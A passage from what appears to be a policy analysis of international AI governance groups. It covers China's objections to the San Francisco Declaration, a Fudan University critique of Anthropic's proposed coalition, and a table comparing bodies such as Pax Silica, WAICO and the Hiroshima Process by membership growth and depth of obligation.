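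China objects to exclusive groups in principle. In November 2026, Science and Technology Daily responded to the San Francisco Declaration with *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, which repeats the Foreign Ministry's position that AI is a common asset of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs. The article adds that taking part in AI governance should not be "a privilege granted by a handful of countries", and that more capable countries have a greater duty to provide public goods.

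Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, argues that Amodei's coalition fits American strategy and that compulsory testing would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers more than Anthropic, which already pays for such tests. Yao and Guo also ask why Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only at home if the aim is to keep all of humanity safe. In their view, the June block showed that siding with the American government did not even protect Anthropic's own business.

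Anthropic's interest in these rules doesn't show that dangerous models can go untested. China also uses exclusion when it suits its interests, as its October 2025 rare-earth rule, since suspended, showed. An open group such as WAICO has few ways to get a reluctant government to accept a burdensome safety rule.

The coalition could answer Beijing better by adopting a rule modelled on the Montreal Protocol, allowing any state that meets the safety standards to buy chips, whether or not it is a member. It could then say that it excludes states for their conduct rather than for which country they are. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement comes close to this, but the San Francisco Declaration has no such clause, and Amodei's political conditions would keep China out even if its developers passed every safety test.

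Some evidence suggests that the world is not dividing as sharply as these arguments imply. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports on 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the G20. The researchers found similar priorities across these bodies, such as accountability, data protection and the effects of AI on work, although they had expected rivalry between the United States and China to have divided them. The bodies pursue these priorities differently. On transparency, for example, Southeast Asian governments emphasise telling people when AI affects a decision about them, while Asia-Pacific economies emphasise human oversight.

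These bodies have agreed on topics but not on who may buy chips or which models are too dangerous to release. According to a CSIS report cited by the Chinese newspaper, many middle powers are joining every group instead of choosing sides, which they can do while membership requires so little of them.

### Growth and depth in the AI groups

| Group | First membership | Present membership | Depth of obligation |
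|---|---|---|---|
| Allied chip controls | 1 state (2022) | 3 states | National export laws, mostly stricter than at the start |
| AUKUS Pillar II | 3 states (2021) | 3 states | Changes to the export laws of all three |
| Quad | 4 states (2007) | 4 states | Voluntary projects |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 10 members (2024) | 10 members | Voluntary joint tests |
| Pax Silica | 7 signatories (2025) | 25 signatories | Political declaration with no binding duties |
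| Hiroshima Process | G7 and the European Union (2023) | 66 members of the Friends Group | Voluntary code for companies, which Friends need only support in spirit |
| Global Partnership on AI | 15 members (2020) | 44 members | Taking part in research and meetings |
| WAICO | 29 signatories (July 2026) | 38 signatories | A founding agreement, but no known limits on AI |

The two groups that depend on changes in national law have three members each, while every group with more than ten members requires little of its members. Most of the large groups had few obligations to begin with, so growth did not weaken them. The Hiroshima Process comes closest to an exception, because the Friends who joined later committed to less than the founders did.

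Only the allied chip controls have both grown and become stricter. They grew from one state to three, largely because of American pressure. The United States has since loosened its own rules by licensing H200 sales to China. The controls also lack the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol. China can't join because the controls are meant to hold it back, and no fund compensates the Netherlands or Japan for lost sales.

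Pax Silica tried to expand its membership first and ask for further commitments later. All nine states that had signed by January 2026 also signed the San Francisco Declaration on the day it was launched in November, but only India did so among the 16 signatories that joined after January. The gap is partly due to slow procedures in the European Union, but the later members also had more doubts about the text, as one would expect if the most willing states join first. The Montreal Protocol dealt with the same problem by treating a country that refused an amendment as an outsider for the chemicals that amendment covered, whereas Pax Silica members have so far lost nothing by refusing the San Francisco Declaration.
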